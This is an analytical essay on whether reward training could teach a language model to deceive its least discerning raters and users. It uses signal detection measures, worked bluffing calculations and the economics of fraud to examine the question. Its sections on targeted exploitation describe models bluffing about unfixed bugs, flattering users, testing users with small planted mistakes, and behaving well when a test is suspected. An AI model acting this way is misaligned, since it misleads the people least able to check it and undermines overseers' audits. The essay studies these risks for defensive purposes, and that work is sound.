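# Could a deceptive model learn to target the least discerning overseers and raters?

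## How evaluators train a model, and how discernment is measured

Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, in stages. The model first learns to predict the next word across a very large body of text. In later stages, developers shape its behaviour, relying heavily on the judgment of evaluators, who may be people or other AI systems. Evaluators read what the model writes and approve it, reject it or pick the better of two answers. Training then makes the kinds of answers they favour more common.

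Evaluators make different mistakes. Some know the subject and others do not, and a few approve nearly everything. A model rewarded for their approval might therefore do best by misleading the people who are easiest to mislead. Whether training pushes a model in that direction depends first on how evaluators' judgments change its behaviour and how much it can infer about who is judging.

### From a judgment to a habit

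The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, describes its simplest form in four steps. People rank several possible outputs of the model. If more than one person judged the same output, the developer combines their verdicts, for instance by majority vote. The developer then trains a second model, the reward model, on these rankings to score any output. Finally, reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to make high-scoring outputs more likely.

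*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), includes a typical comparison between two answers to a question about whether the model knows who the South African president is. One answer is "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa, adds that this was true at the model's last update, and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second, longer answer. A rater who follows South African politics could have chosen it on the facts, but one who doesn't would have had to rely on something else, perhaps its careful tone. The recorded choice would be the same in either case.

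The reward model turns many such records into numbers. Write x for the prompt, y for an answer and r(x, y) for the score. The usual assumption, the Bradley-Terry model, is that the chance of an evaluator preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

Two answers with equal scores each win half the time, and an answer that scores one point higher wins 73% of the time. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the recorded choices most probable. Training then maximises the average score minus a penalty, which is τ times a measure of how far the model's answers have drifted from those of a reference version. Liu and colleagues say the penalty is meant to stop the model from exploiting weaknesses in the reward model instead of improving.

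The solution to that problem shows that small differences in approval can have large effects. At the optimum, the odds of one answer over another equal their original odds multiplied by e^(Δr/τ), where Δr is the gap in their scores. If the gap is 0.1 and τ is 0.05, two answers that began equally likely end up at odds of about seven to one. The formula doesn't account for why evaluators preferred one answer to the other.

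Variants of the loop differ mainly in where the score comes from. Some methods, such as direct preference optimisation, skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons. Others replace the human with an AI judge, a language model that grades another model's output. In the version that *RubricArmor* (2026) describes, the judge marks each requirement on a list as pass or fail, and the reward is the share of passes, so an answer that meets seven of ten requirements earns 0.7. Large developers mix several such signals. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company weighs correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and the relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

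### What the model can see of its evaluators

The score r(x, y) depends on the prompt and the answer, not on who judged the answer, so the reward model combines the judgments of careful and careless evaluators into a single prediction. A model can adapt to a particular evaluator only if its input contains a cue, meaning a piece of information about that evaluator. The number of cues varies greatly between paid raters, users and AI judges.

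How much a conversation reveals about a paid rater depends on how the work is arranged, and Meta uses two arrangements. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes training the chat characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger, with trained annotators supplying the main reward. In some sessions, the annotator judges the last reply in a finished conversation. Someone else wrote the messages the model was answering, so they carry little or no information about the annotator. In other sessions, the annotator chats with the character and judges each reply as it arrives, so the conversation contains the annotator's own vocabulary, spelling and factual mistakes. Meta's reward model takes in the conversation history, along with the system prompt and the character's instructions. A reward model like this could learn that people who write in a certain way approve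 more readily, even though no entry names the rater.

Of all evaluators, users reveal the most about themselves, because they judge answers to their own questions, often after a long exchange about a job, an illness or a marriage. Some products also store a memory of earlier conversations. User feedback includes thumbs up or down, free-form comments and indirect signs such as the length of the user's reply, according to *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025). Developers treat this feedback with some caution. Nie and colleagues found user signals noisy even after extensive filtering, and selected training examples using only two of them, whether the user continued the conversation and whether the user gave a thumbs-up. User feedback thus had a secondary role at Meta, though OpenAI added thumbs data as a reward signal in an April 2025 update.

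A model in training usually doesn't see the AI judge, which reads its answer after the task is done. If one judge grades everything, the model has no less discerning judge to target, and any weakness in that judge affects the whole reward. A model can tell judges apart only where different judges grade recognisably different tasks. It may still reason about being graded. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026), in *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, study reasoning in which a model considers its own situation, such as being under evaluation. This reasoning increased during training, and they note that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

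### Pooled and targeted exploitation

In pooled exploitation, a model learns one behaviour whose flaws pass often enough across all its evaluators to be rewarded on average, such as attaching confident citations to weak claims whoever is asking. Similarly, if a student's essays go to several markers and few of them check references, padding every bibliography with unread books raises the student's average grade, even if the student knows nothing about any one marker.

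In targeted exploitation, a model deceives when cues suggest a credulous evaluator and behaves well otherwise. It acts like a student who learns which marker never checks sources, makes up citations in essays for that marker, and cites honestly in the rest. Such a model would give real citations to a user who writes like a librarian and invented ones to a user who writes like a hurried teenager.

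Pooled exploitation and targeting call for different checks. If a model pads its answers for everyone, a careful evaluator who samples its output will find the padding. A selective model's work looks clean to the evaluators best able to catch the fault, so a developer who has experts audit it in their own words and under their own names could come away reassured. Both behaviors need a reward that tracks approval imperfectly, but targeting also needs cues that distinguish evaluators and a reward that differs with those cues.

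### Misleading behaviour and strategic deception

Neither definition mentions intent. *AI Deception* (2025) applies the word deception to any behaviour that induces false beliefs and leads to outcomes in line with the system's objectives, whatever mental states, if any, lie behind it. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, also start from the effect on the recipient, but then distinguish between explanations for it.

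Shi and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that tells a user a supplement has strong clinical evidence for treating anxiety. The same sentence could have different causes. The model may lack accurate information and produce a plausible sentence. It may have access to mixed or negative evidence but agree with the user because training rewarded agreement. Or it may have an objective, such as keeping the user engaged, that the user's false belief serves. Shi and colleagues call misleading output behavioural deception when it arises as a side effect of training, with no evidence that the model selected it to advance an objective. For strategic deception, they ask for evidence that the system pursues an objective, represents misleading the recipient as a way to advance it, and selects the deceptive output on that basis.

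A transcript alone will seldom supply this. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, describes a machine that tosses two coins, one to decide whether it trades on inside information and one to decide whether it admits doing so. A quarter of the time it trades and conceals the trade. A researcher who looks only at outcomes would record deceit on those runs, though nothing in the machine selected concealment for its effect. Learned behaviour can also depend on something other than what the trainers intended. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, cite an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run right, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level.

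A model may also single out certain users without trying to influence what they believe. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) discuss a model fine-tuned to give wrong answers whenever the user's name is Alice. They think the model is probably carrying out a trained response to the name, without trying to make Alice believe anything in particular. They call this conditioned deception, and reserve the term "tactical" for an act chosen because of its effect on another's state of mind, such as a bluff at poker.

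Neither pooled nor targeted exploitation strictly requires strategy. Shi and colleagues list targeted manipulation of users among the emerging strategic risks, but selective behaviour alone does not meet their three conditions. Strategic deception is required for the further claim that a model deceives credulous people because it represents them as credulous. The distinction matters for predicting whom a model will mislead and when. A model with trained reflexes will mislead people who resemble those who rewarded it during training, but not gullible people of an unfamiliar type. A model that estimates what its reader will notice could also target those unfamiliar people, and could behave well whenever it suspected a test.

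Experiments can distinguish between these possibilities, with some effort. Smith and colleagues give the example of a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, and then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining at an owner who is plainly sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens doors. The equivalent test for a model is to keep the trained cue but tell the model that this user will check every claim. If the behaviour continued, that would suggest a reflex. If it stopped, that would be weaker evidence against one, since the model may have a separate learned habit of caution around people who check.

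Shkolnikov proposes comparing falsehoods that benefit the model with falsehoods that do not. For example, denying a trade that took place protects the gains, while confessing to one that never happened brings nothing. A model that favours falsehoods only when they benefit it shows some sensitivity to the advantage. In experiments on two families of openly available models, Shkolnikov found deceptive-looking behaviour without the matching mechanism, and also direct evidence that what the recipient knows can affect a model's preference for deceiving. Even this evidence does not show that the strategy originated in the model, but that matters less for the question of evaluators, because training is the suspected source.

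### Discernment and leniency

An evaluator may be easy to deceive because they cannot tell flawed answers from sound ones, or because they can tell them apart fairly well but flag an answer only when it looks very bad. Psychologists separate these two weaknesses with signal detection theory. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) lists lie detection and industrial inspection among the theory's uses.

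Treat a flaw as the signal. Every output leaves the rater with some impression of wrongness, stronger on average for flawed outputs than for sound ones, though the two ranges overlap. The rater flags an output when the impression passes a personal threshold. Discernment, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. Leniency, written c, is the distance of the threshold from the point midway between them. Both follow from two observable rates:

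d′ = z(share of flawed outputs flagged) − z(share of sound outputs flagged)

c = −½ × [z(share of flawed outputs flagged) + z(share of sound outputs flagged)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 69% becomes 0.5 and 31% becomes −0.5. A d′ of zero means the rater cannot tell the two apart. A positive c means the rater is reluctant to flag. Textbooks call this "conservative", which can be confusing because a rater who is conservative about reporting flaws is lenient towards the model.

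Three invented raters show that d′ and c can vary independently. Rater A is careful and flags 69% of flawed outputs and 31% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 0.5 − (−0.5) = 1 and a c of 0. Rater B is trusting and flags 38% of flawed outputs and 10% of sound ones. The z-values are −0.3 and −1.3, so d′ is also 1, but c is 0.8. Rater C is inattentive and flags 56% of flawed outputs and 44% of sound ones, which gives a d′ of 0.3 and a c of 0.

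| Rater | d′ | c | Approves flawed outputs | Approves sound outputs | Picks the flawed output of a pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful A | 1 | 0 | 31% | 69% | 24% |
| Trusting B | 1 | 0.8 | 62% | 90% | 24% |
| Inattentive C | 0.3 | 0 | 44% | 56% | 42% |

C is by far the least discerning of the three, yet B approves far more flawed work than C does. The rate of wrongful approval, which is the share of flawed outputs an evaluator approves, equals Φ(c − d′/2), where Φ is the inverse of z and converts positions back into proportions. Half a point of extra leniency (c) therefore cancels the effect of a full point of extra discernment (d′) on this rate. An expert with a d′ of 2 and a c of 1.3 would approve 62% of flawed outputs, just as B does. So a credulous evaluator, meaning one with a high rate of wrongful approval, may be a lenient expert.

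The last column shows how the raters do when they must choose between a sound and a flawed output. This choice doesn't depend on a threshold, so Stanislaw and Todorov treat it as a measure of discernment alone. The rater chooses correctly with probability Φ(d′/√2), provided neither position in the pair has an advantage. On this measure, A and B perform identically, and C is the easiest to deceive. Leniency is therefore a danger mainly where feedback consists of separate verdicts, such as a user's thumbs-up or an AI judge's pass, while comparisons of the kind Meta's annotators make expose poor discernment.

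Ordinary quality checks on raters can fail to separate ability from threshold. Coyne names two main ways to validate annotators' work: agreement with one another and agreement with the designers' own "gold" labels. On a test with equal numbers of flawed and sound outputs, A would give the right verdict 69% of the time and B 64%. B would look slightly less able on a single accuracy score, although the two have the same ability and differ only in threshold. A shifted threshold and a loss of discernment also need different remedies. Stanislaw and Todorov report that factory inspectors often catch fewer faulty items as a shift wears on, usually because their threshold has moved and not because they see less well. That finding has led to remedies that would not work if the inspectors' discernment had declined instead.

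Measuring d′ requires sound outputs as well as planted flaws, since a rater who flags everything catches every flaw. It also requires a reasonable number of each. A rater who flags ten out of ten planted flaws has a rate of 100%, for which z is infinite. A common correction adds 0.5 to each count of flagged items and 1 to each total, which turns ten out of ten into about 95%.

Discernment is harder to measure in AI judges. d′ can be separated from c only if a judge's impressions of flawed and sound items follow normal curves of equal spread. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, tested three language models on 168,000 factual judgments and found unequal spreads in all of them. On a measure that equals 1 when the spreads match, models tuned to follow instructions scored between 0.52 and 0.63, compared with about 0.80 for human recognition memory. A difference in d′ between two AI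 judges may therefore partly reflect a difference in leniency. A safer measure for AI judges is the area under a curve that plots flaws caught against false alarms at every threshold.

Both numbers apply only when there is a fact about whether the output is flawed, as with a wrong dosage or a broken program. They don't suit a choice between two styles of poem. Coyne argues that on open-ended questions in general, an annotator may be exercising authority over how the system should behave rather than reporting a fact. A person's d′ also varies with the subject and the model. The same doctor may have a high d′ for medical errors and a low one for legal errors. Training that teaches a model to hide its mistakes better brings the two sets of impressions closer together, which lowers the d′ of everyone who reads its answers. Training that makes all its answers look more polished has the same effect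 as raising c.

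## When reward favours deceiving some evaluators and not others

The incentive to deceive an evaluator depends on how much more approval a deceptive answer gets than the honest answer the model could have given instead. A high rate of wrongful approval does not create this incentive by itself. For example, a rater who approves 62% of flawed work and 90% of sound work still favours sound work.

The calculations here are original and do not come from a published study. They apply the formulas for d′ and c to the three invented raters (careful A, trusting B and inattentive C). They illustrate how the incentive works but do not estimate its size in any real product.

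### The gain from deceiving one evaluator

For an evaluator i, let the gain from deception be

gᵢ = P(i approves the deceptive answer) − P(i approves the honest answer).

If the gain is positive, reward from this evaluator favours deception. If it is negative, reward favours honesty.

Take a question that the model can answer well. The evaluator approves a sound answer with probability Φ(c + d′/2) and a flawed one with probability Φ(c − d′/2), so

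gᵢ = Φ(c − d′/2) − Φ(c + d′/2).

Because Φ is an increasing function, the gain is negative for any evaluator with a d′ above zero, however lenient. It is about −38 percentage points with A, −28 with B and −12 with C. The same holds for pairwise comparisons, because an evaluator with a positive d′ picks the sound answer more than half the time. Even a poor judge therefore pushes a model towards good work when the model can produce it.

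Deception can therefore earn more reward than honesty only when the honest response would not be an ordinary sound answer. The model may be unable to do the task, so that honesty means admitting failure, or it may know the answer but the answer is unwelcome. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) simulates conversations of both kinds. In one set, a booking tool returns an error that the user cannot see, and the simulated user tends to react badly when told about it. In another, simulated users tell a chatbot therapist about a habit such as gambling or theft and want encouragement to continue.

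When the truth is unwelcome, reward can favour deceiving even a discerning evaluator. Suppose A approves only 25% of accurate reviews of A's own business plan, because most are harsh. If flattering reviews pass at A's usual rate of 31%, their approval rate is six percentage points higher than that of accurate ones.

An evaluator who approves everything gives no incentive either way, because honest and deceptive answers are equally certain to be approved. Such evaluators can shrink honesty's advantage in a pool but never reverse it. If they make up half of the pool and honesty has a nine-point advantage among the rest, its advantage in the whole pool is four and a half points.

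### Admitting failure or bluffing

Suppose a user asks for a bug fix that the model cannot produce. The model can admit this, or it can bluff by claiming the bug is fixed. Suppose also that every rater approves an admission 40% of the time, and approves a bluff as often as any other flawed output.

The table shows the gain for each rater and how that gain would change a model that starts out bluffing 1% of the time. The score is the chance of approval, and τ, the weight on staying close to the original model, is 0.05.

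| Rater | Approves admission | Approves bluff | Gain from bluffing | Bluffing rate after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful A | 40% | 31% | −9 points | 0.2% |
| Trusting B | 40% | 62% | +22 points | 44% |
| Inattentive C | 40% | 44% | +4 points | 2% |

The last column assumes that the model can tell exactly who is evaluating it. The same reward signal then makes it more honest with A but leads it to bluff habitually with B.

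The result depends heavily on the assumption that all three raters approve admissions equally often. B is as discerning as A and differs only in being more lenient, and a lenient person might well be lenient about admissions too. If an admission made the same impression on all three raters but each applied their own threshold, A and C would still approve 40% of admissions, but B would approve 71%. Bluffing B would then lose nine points, and C would be the only rater worth bluffing.

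So an evaluator who is lenient about everything does not reward bluffing, while one who is lenient about confident answers and strict about admissions rewards it strongly. In comparisons, where leniency plays no part, A and B would each pick the bluff over the admission 43% of the time under the same assumption about impressions, and C would pick it 53% of the time. To find out which raters create the incentive to bluff, a developer therefore has to measure their approval of honest admissions as well as of flawed and sound work.

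### Mixed pools and the strength of a cue

Return to the case in which everyone approves 40% of admissions, and suppose the pool contains only A's and B's. Without a cue, the model has to treat them alike, and the gain from bluffing is the average over the pool. If p is the share of B's, bluffing pays when

21.8p − 9.15(1 − p) > 0,

which requires p to exceed 9.15 / (9.15 + 21.8), or about 30%. Below that share, reward favours admitting failure to everyone. Above it, reward favours bluffing everyone, including the careful raters who would have preferred the admission.

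A cue changes the calculation by changing the odds that the evaluator is a B. Bluffing whenever the cue appears pays if

P(cue | B) / P(cue | A) > (9.15 / 21.8) × (1 − p) / p.

If B's make up 2% of the pool, the right-hand side is about 21, so the cue must be about 21 times as common among B's as among A's. Of 10,000 conversations, 200 would be with B's and 9,800 with A's. A cue that appeared in 42% of the B conversations and 2% of the A conversations would be just enough. It would appear in 84 conversations with B's, gaining about 22 points in each, and 196 with A's, losing about nine points in each.

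| Share of B's in the pool | Average gain from bluffing everyone | How many times as common the cue must be among B's |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | −8.5 points | 21 |
| 5% | −7.6 points | 8 |
| 10% | −6.1 points | 3.8 |
| 20% | −3.0 points | 1.7 |
| 30% | +0.1 points | no cue needed |

Williams and colleagues likewise note that if a model is uncertain whether a user is exploitable, the expected reward for harmful behaviour depends on how common exploitable users are.

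A 21-fold difference can come from several weaker cues combined. The ratios of independent cues multiply, so three cues that are each three times as common among B's together give a ratio of 27. A long conversation contains many weak cues, though related ones, such as spelling and vocabulary, add less than multiplying their ratios would suggest. A cue can be any trait that correlates with easy approval, whether or not it describes gullibility. Williams and colleagues found that even a user's favourite colour could work.

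At the break-even point, targeting is also rather inaccurate. Of the 280 people in the example who receive a bluff, 70% are careful A's, who flag it more than two-thirds of the time. A developer who reads the flagged answers would have a good chance of noticing. For 90% of the people who receive a bluff to be B's, the cue would have to be about 440 times as common among B's as among A's. The worst case for auditors is a model that looks honest to nearly every careful evaluator, and this requires much stronger evidence about the person than is needed for reward to favour targeting.

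### What pooled judgments hide, and what still gets through

A developer who trains one reward model on everyone's judgments usually leaves out who made each one. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term "hidden context" for information that affects the feedback but isn't given to the reward model as input. In their example, a college admissions chatbot's customers come mostly from well-off families, and most would prefer to see something other than information about a grant for low-income students. Training therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which greatly disadvantages the few who need it.

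Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that the reward model instead approximates, for each prompt, the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers one answer to another. With unlimited data and a flexible enough model, it ranks answers by their Borda score, which is an answer's average chance of beating a randomly drawn alternative.

The same averaging applies to approvals. In a pool with 40% B's, a pooled reward model would score the bluff at 43 and the admission at 40, so training would favour bluffing everyone. With 20% B's, it would score them at 37 and 40, so training would favour admitting failure to everyone. The scores don't show in either case that two kinds of rater disagree. Pooling therefore removes the means of targeting particular raters, but training can still reward bluffing everyone.

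Developers could try to correct for unreliable raters. Liu and colleagues describe methods that give each annotator a reliability parameter β and multiply the difference between two scores by it, so that a careless rater's predicted choices are closer to 50–50. That suits raters who make random mistakes, but credulity can be a consistent preference for the wrong answer. In the comparison above, C picks the bluff 53% of the time and A picks it 43% of the time, and no positive values of β can produce rates on opposite sides of 50%.

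Anonymity is also incomplete. Because the average is taken prompt by prompt, it reflects particular raters wherever certain prompts tend to reach them.

In paid work, a prompt's topic is probably the strongest clue to how discerning its evaluator is. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to train AI systems, interviews applicants on their area of expertise, and its contractors then grade an AI system's attempts at tasks such as a financial memo or a legal brief. Fortune (2026) reported that the company hired 30,000 contractors in the previous year, with advertised rates from $10 an hour for bilingual experts to $150 for finance experts. A prompt about bond pricing has therefore probably gone to somebody who knows finance, so the topic mostly indicates a more discerning evaluator. It would indicate a less discerning one in fields where a company has few specialists and uses generalists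 instead. A prompt's language could also indicate a less discerning evaluator if the raters for that language are few or hurried.

User feedback varies with topic as well. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's AI chatbot would add a heart emoji (a "Love Reaction") to an answer. The reactions clustered in conversations about emotional bonds with the AI, recommendations and personal writing. Each training example included up to ten turns of history, enough to reveal a lot about a person's style and mood. The study shows that a reward model used on a real product received information that predicts approval, but not that people who give hearts are bad at spotting errors.

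Some differences between people don't show in their behaviour. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, model a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the outcomes. If the user mistakes half of all failures for successes, an option that works 40% of the time will seem to work 70% of the time. This user makes choices with exactly the same probabilities as an unbiased user whose option really works 70% of the time, so an observer who sees only the choices can only guess which user is which.

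That result limits what a model could infer from clicks, but a chatbot also receives what people write about themselves, and it can test users. Biechy and colleagues prove that a test can expose confirmation bias, the tendency to discount evidence against what one already believes. The observer makes an option the user already trusts fail several times in a row. A biased user keeps choosing that option when an unbiased user would give it up. In conversation, a model could similarly make a small, checkable mistake early on and decide how to continue based on whether the user objects. Ordinary training could reward this habit if the user's reaction predicted later approval.

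### Why paid raters are harder to single out than users

Williams and colleagues argue that paid annotators are harder to target than users. A model generally has no information about the annotator who will judge its answer, so it cannot exploit that person's weaknesses. It can learn only gaming that works on average across all the annotators, and the same applies to AI judges. A user, by contrast, writes the conversation and then rates it, so the model has information about its rater.

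They make an exception for annotators who talk to the model themselves, as Anthropic's annotators did for an assistant it described in 2022. The exception also covers Meta's live sessions with its chat characters.

How far the argument holds today depends on how companies divide the work. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese report on people who train AI for a living, describes two divisions through one worker, Katya. She joined a Mercor project in which several hundred people wrote questions that a user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made that answer ideal. Other workers then reviewed the result. When the client cancelled that project, Mercor offered her another, rating a chatbot's conversations with real users. Many of the users seemed to be people in Malaysia and Vietnam practising their English.

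The rating project fits the argument of Williams and colleagues well. The learners made the spelling mistakes and asked the questions about grammar, but Katya gave the verdict, so a model that adapted to the learners' gullibility would have gained nothing from her. The writing project is less clear-cut, because whoever writes the prompt also sets the standard for judging the answer. If people who write vague prompts also write vague lists, the prompt's wording indicates which claims nobody will check, no matter who applies the list later. No study has measured how strong that link is.

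AI companies moved towards such lists because simple ratings were a weak check. According to 凤凰网, chatbots trained on ratings had become good at sounding clever but were still too unreliable to be of much use, and AI companies have since paid professionals billions of dollars to write strict standards for their own fields. A strict list reduces the approval a bluff can win from a careless rater, but only for claims the list covers.

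Paid work has another protection that user feedback lacks, because several raters can judge the same answer. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers reduce these judgments to a majority vote before training. If only 2% of raters are B's, they will almost never form a majority, so they will have almost no effect on the labels. Feedback on a private conversation comes from one user, so no careful person's vote can offset it.

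A model can learn to deceive a pool of raters without any cue about who is rating, so making raters harder to single out doesn't necessarily make them harder to deceive. Even with anonymous raters, a model may also learn to behave differently depending on the prompt and continue to do so after training. If hurried-sounding prompts happened to go to lenient raters, for example, the model could become less careful with hurried users, who had no part in its training.

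### Other signals and the cost of detection

The user's verdict is rarely the whole reward. Suppose the model identifies a B perfectly, but the reward also includes the score of an AI judge that is as careful as A. Bluffing gains 21.8 points from the user and loses 9.15 from the judge, so it raises the total reward only if the user's verdict makes up more than about 30% of that reward, the same threshold as for the share of B's in a pool. OpenAI gave a similar explanation for its sycophantic update of April 2025. It believes the changes in that update, including the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, together weakened a primary reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy. It also said users' stored memories sometimes made the effects worse, though it had no evidence that they did so broadly.

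This protection works only if the careful judge scores the same conversations. In the Meta experiment, Han and colleagues used three reward models, for helpfulness, safety and Love Reactions, and gave each its own set of prompts. Answers rewarded for predicted Love Reactions were therefore not scored for helpfulness or safety. The other two reward models could restrain the model's behaviour in those conversations only to the extent that what it learned from their prompts carried over.

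A strategic model, one that selects deception because it serves an objective, might also weigh what happens after a failed bluff. If qᵢ is the chance that evaluator i flags the bluff, and K is the further cost to the model's objective when that happens, the model compares

gᵢ − qᵢK

with zero. The gain already counts the lost approval, so K covers only later consequences, such as an investigation or retraining.

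Even a small penalty changes who is worth deceiving. A flags 69% of bluffs, C flags 56% and B flags 38%. If K equals ten points of approval, the net gain from bluffing falls to −16 with A and about −2 with C, but remains at +18 with B. The model would also need stronger evidence that it faces a B before bluffing. If B's make up 2% of the pool, the cue would have to be about 44 times as common among them, up from 21. If the model is certain it faces a B, bluffing remains worthwhile until K reaches about 57 points. Smaller penalties reduce deception but concentrate what remains on the people least likely to report it. Cormac Herley's model of online fraud rests on a related trade-off between the victims a fraudster finds and the effort wasted on everyone else.

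K probably also differs between evaluators. A flag from an expert auditor may lead to retraining, whereas one thumbs-down among millions may have no effect. Timing also matters, because a user might give a false booking confirmation a thumbs-up on Monday and discover only on Friday that there is no reservation. OpenAI concluded in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. If later discoveries fed back into the reward, even a model with no strategy would learn from them.

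### Whether a 2% minority is too small to matter

If B's are 2% of users, bluffing only them raises average approval by 2% of 22 points, or less than half a point. One might expect so small a gain to have no effect on training, or to be hidden by noise.

The mathematics of the optimum does not support that expectation, because the multiplier e^(Δr/τ), as Liu and colleagues derive it, applies to each prompt separately, regardless of how often the prompt occurs. A model that reached the optimum would bluff an identifiable B 44% of the time whether B's were half of its users or one in a million.

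The objection has more force in real training, which stops short of the optimum. The model has to try bluffing B's before training can reward it. Han and colleagues report runs on the order of 10,000 steps with 128 examples each, or about 1.3 million examples. If 2% of those came from B's, and the model began by bluffing 1% of the time, the run would include about 250 bluffs to B's. That is enough to distinguish 62% approval from 40%, since chance would shift the rate by only about three points. But the run would also include some 12,500 bluffs to A's, which mostly fail. A network that had not yet learned to use the cue would learn from these to avoid bluffing in general. If the language model is trained on a reward model's scores instead of directly on users' ratings, the reward model has to learn the exception for B's first. Otherwise, the language model won't be rewarded for learning it.

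Rare groups can nevertheless supply a large share of the training signal. Users added Love Reactions to only about 0.1% of the Meta chatbot's messages, but Han and colleagues raised their share to 10% of the reward model's training data. In a live test, the most strongly optimised version received 28% more Love Reactions than the baseline. It had also learned to say "bye" more often, in 2.8% of its answers, up from 0.7%, because people often leave a Love Reaction at the end of a chat. These reactions came from users in general, not from a small group of credulous people, so the experiment answers the part of the objection about rarity but doesn't demonstrate targeting.

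Differences in who leaves feedback could have a similar effect. If B's are 2% of users but leave feedback ten times as often as the rest, they provide 17% of it. The selection of training examples can increase a minority's share further. Williams and colleagues trained models to imitate the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations and avoid the lowest-rated sixteenth. A group that makes up 2% of conversations could fill up to 32% of the highest-rated set if all of its members gave top ratings. Under those conditions, and with cues that described the users' characters, the models did learn to target a 2% minority. The same incentive would have much less effect if a developer sampled conversations evenly and there were only faint cues to the user's character.

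## What the economics of fraud says about choosing victims

Fraudsters have a similar problem. Only a few of the people they could approach will pay, and those few look much like the rest. In *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?*, Cormac Herley (2012) works out whom a profit-seeking attacker should pursue. He takes the detection theory used to separate discernment from leniency in raters and applies it to the attacker, who has to tell good targets from bad ones.

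### Herley's model

Of N people, M are viable, meaning that attacking each one always brings a net profit G. Attacking anyone else brings nothing, and the attacker loses C, the cost of trying. The density of viable people is d = M/N. A viable person must be persuadable and have money that the attacker can extract. A thief who steals a rich person's banking password but cannot move the money irreversibly has wasted the effort.

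The attacker cannot see who is viable, but can score people on what is visible, such as where they live and work, and attack everyone above some threshold. If t is the share of viable people attacked and f the share of non-viable people attacked, the expected profit is

E = N × [d·t·G − (1 − d)·f·C].

Attacking everyone makes both t and f equal to 1, and then the profit is positive only if

d > C / (G + C).

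If 1% of people are viable, a success must bring in more than 99 times what an attempt costs for the fraud to be profitable. If attempts cost nothing, as with spam, one viable person is enough.

An attacker who can't make money from everyone has to be selective. Lowering the threshold raises both t and f, and the ROC curve plots one against the other for every possible threshold. It starts steep, because the people with the highest scores are mostly viable, and flattens as the attacker works down the list. A small step down the list adds Δt of the viable people and Δf of the others. It brings in d·Δt·G and costs (1 − d)·Δf·C, so profit peaks where the two are equal:

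Δt / Δf = [(1 − d) / d] × (C / G).

Herley works through an example in which the gain is nine times the cost of an attack and the attacker's score ranks a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If 100 of 1,000 people are viable, attacking everyone only breaks even. At the best threshold, the attacker pursues 82 of the viable people and 164 of the other 900, for a profit of about 570 times the cost of one attack. If only ten of the 1,000 are viable, the required slope rises from 1 to 11, and the attacker pursues three or four viable people and 13 others, for a profit of about 18 times the cost of one attack. A tenfold drop in density therefore cuts the number of victims 24-fold and the profit more than 30-fold.

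### Why rare victims mostly escape

The effect grows as victims become rarer. The table applies Herley's formulas to 200 million people, with a gain 100 times the cost.

| Viable people | Victims found if the score ranks 90% of pairs correctly | Victims found if it ranks 99% correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 (1 in 1,000) | 72,000 | 165,000 |
| 20,000 (1 in 10,000) | 1,000 | 12,000 |
| 2,000 (1 in 100,000) | 4 | 650 |
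| 200 (1 in 1,000,000) | 0.003 | 25 |

Between the last two rows, the number of victims falls more than 1,000-fold for the attacker with the weaker score. A factor of ten comes from there being fewer viable people, and the rest comes from the higher threshold for attacking. When one person in 100,000 is viable, a person is worth attacking only if their score is about 1,000 times as common among viable people as among others. When one in a million is viable, the score must be 10,000 times as common, and hardly any viable people have such a score. With the better score, the number of victims falls only about 26-fold, so the thousandfold drop depends on the attacker being a mediocre judge of people.

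An attacker needs examples to learn to recognise victims, and Herley argues that these are hard to get when victims are rare. Ranking 99% of pairs correctly might require hundreds of known victims, and the attacker can't find that many without already being able to recognise them. Other criminals are competitors and unlikely to share their records. Bad luck is also hard to tell from a bad plan. An attacker who succeeds once in 1,000 attempts on average has a 37% chance of finding nobody in the first 1,000. At $20 an attempt, that attacker has lost $20,000 and doesn't know whether to continue. Where victims are common, the money taken from early ones covers the expense of learning.

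### The implausible email

According to Herley, scammers say they are from Nigeria because it makes the opening email work as a classifier. Sending that email costs almost nothing, but each reply starts a correspondence that takes the scammer's time, and the time is wasted if the person sees through the story halfway. A tale of West African millions puts off anyone who has seen one before, or who thinks to look it up or ask a friend, and leaves a small group who may go on to pay. A more believable letter would bring more replies, including more from people who would eventually pay, but Herley argues that the scammer would lose more on the extra dropouts than the extra victims would bring in.

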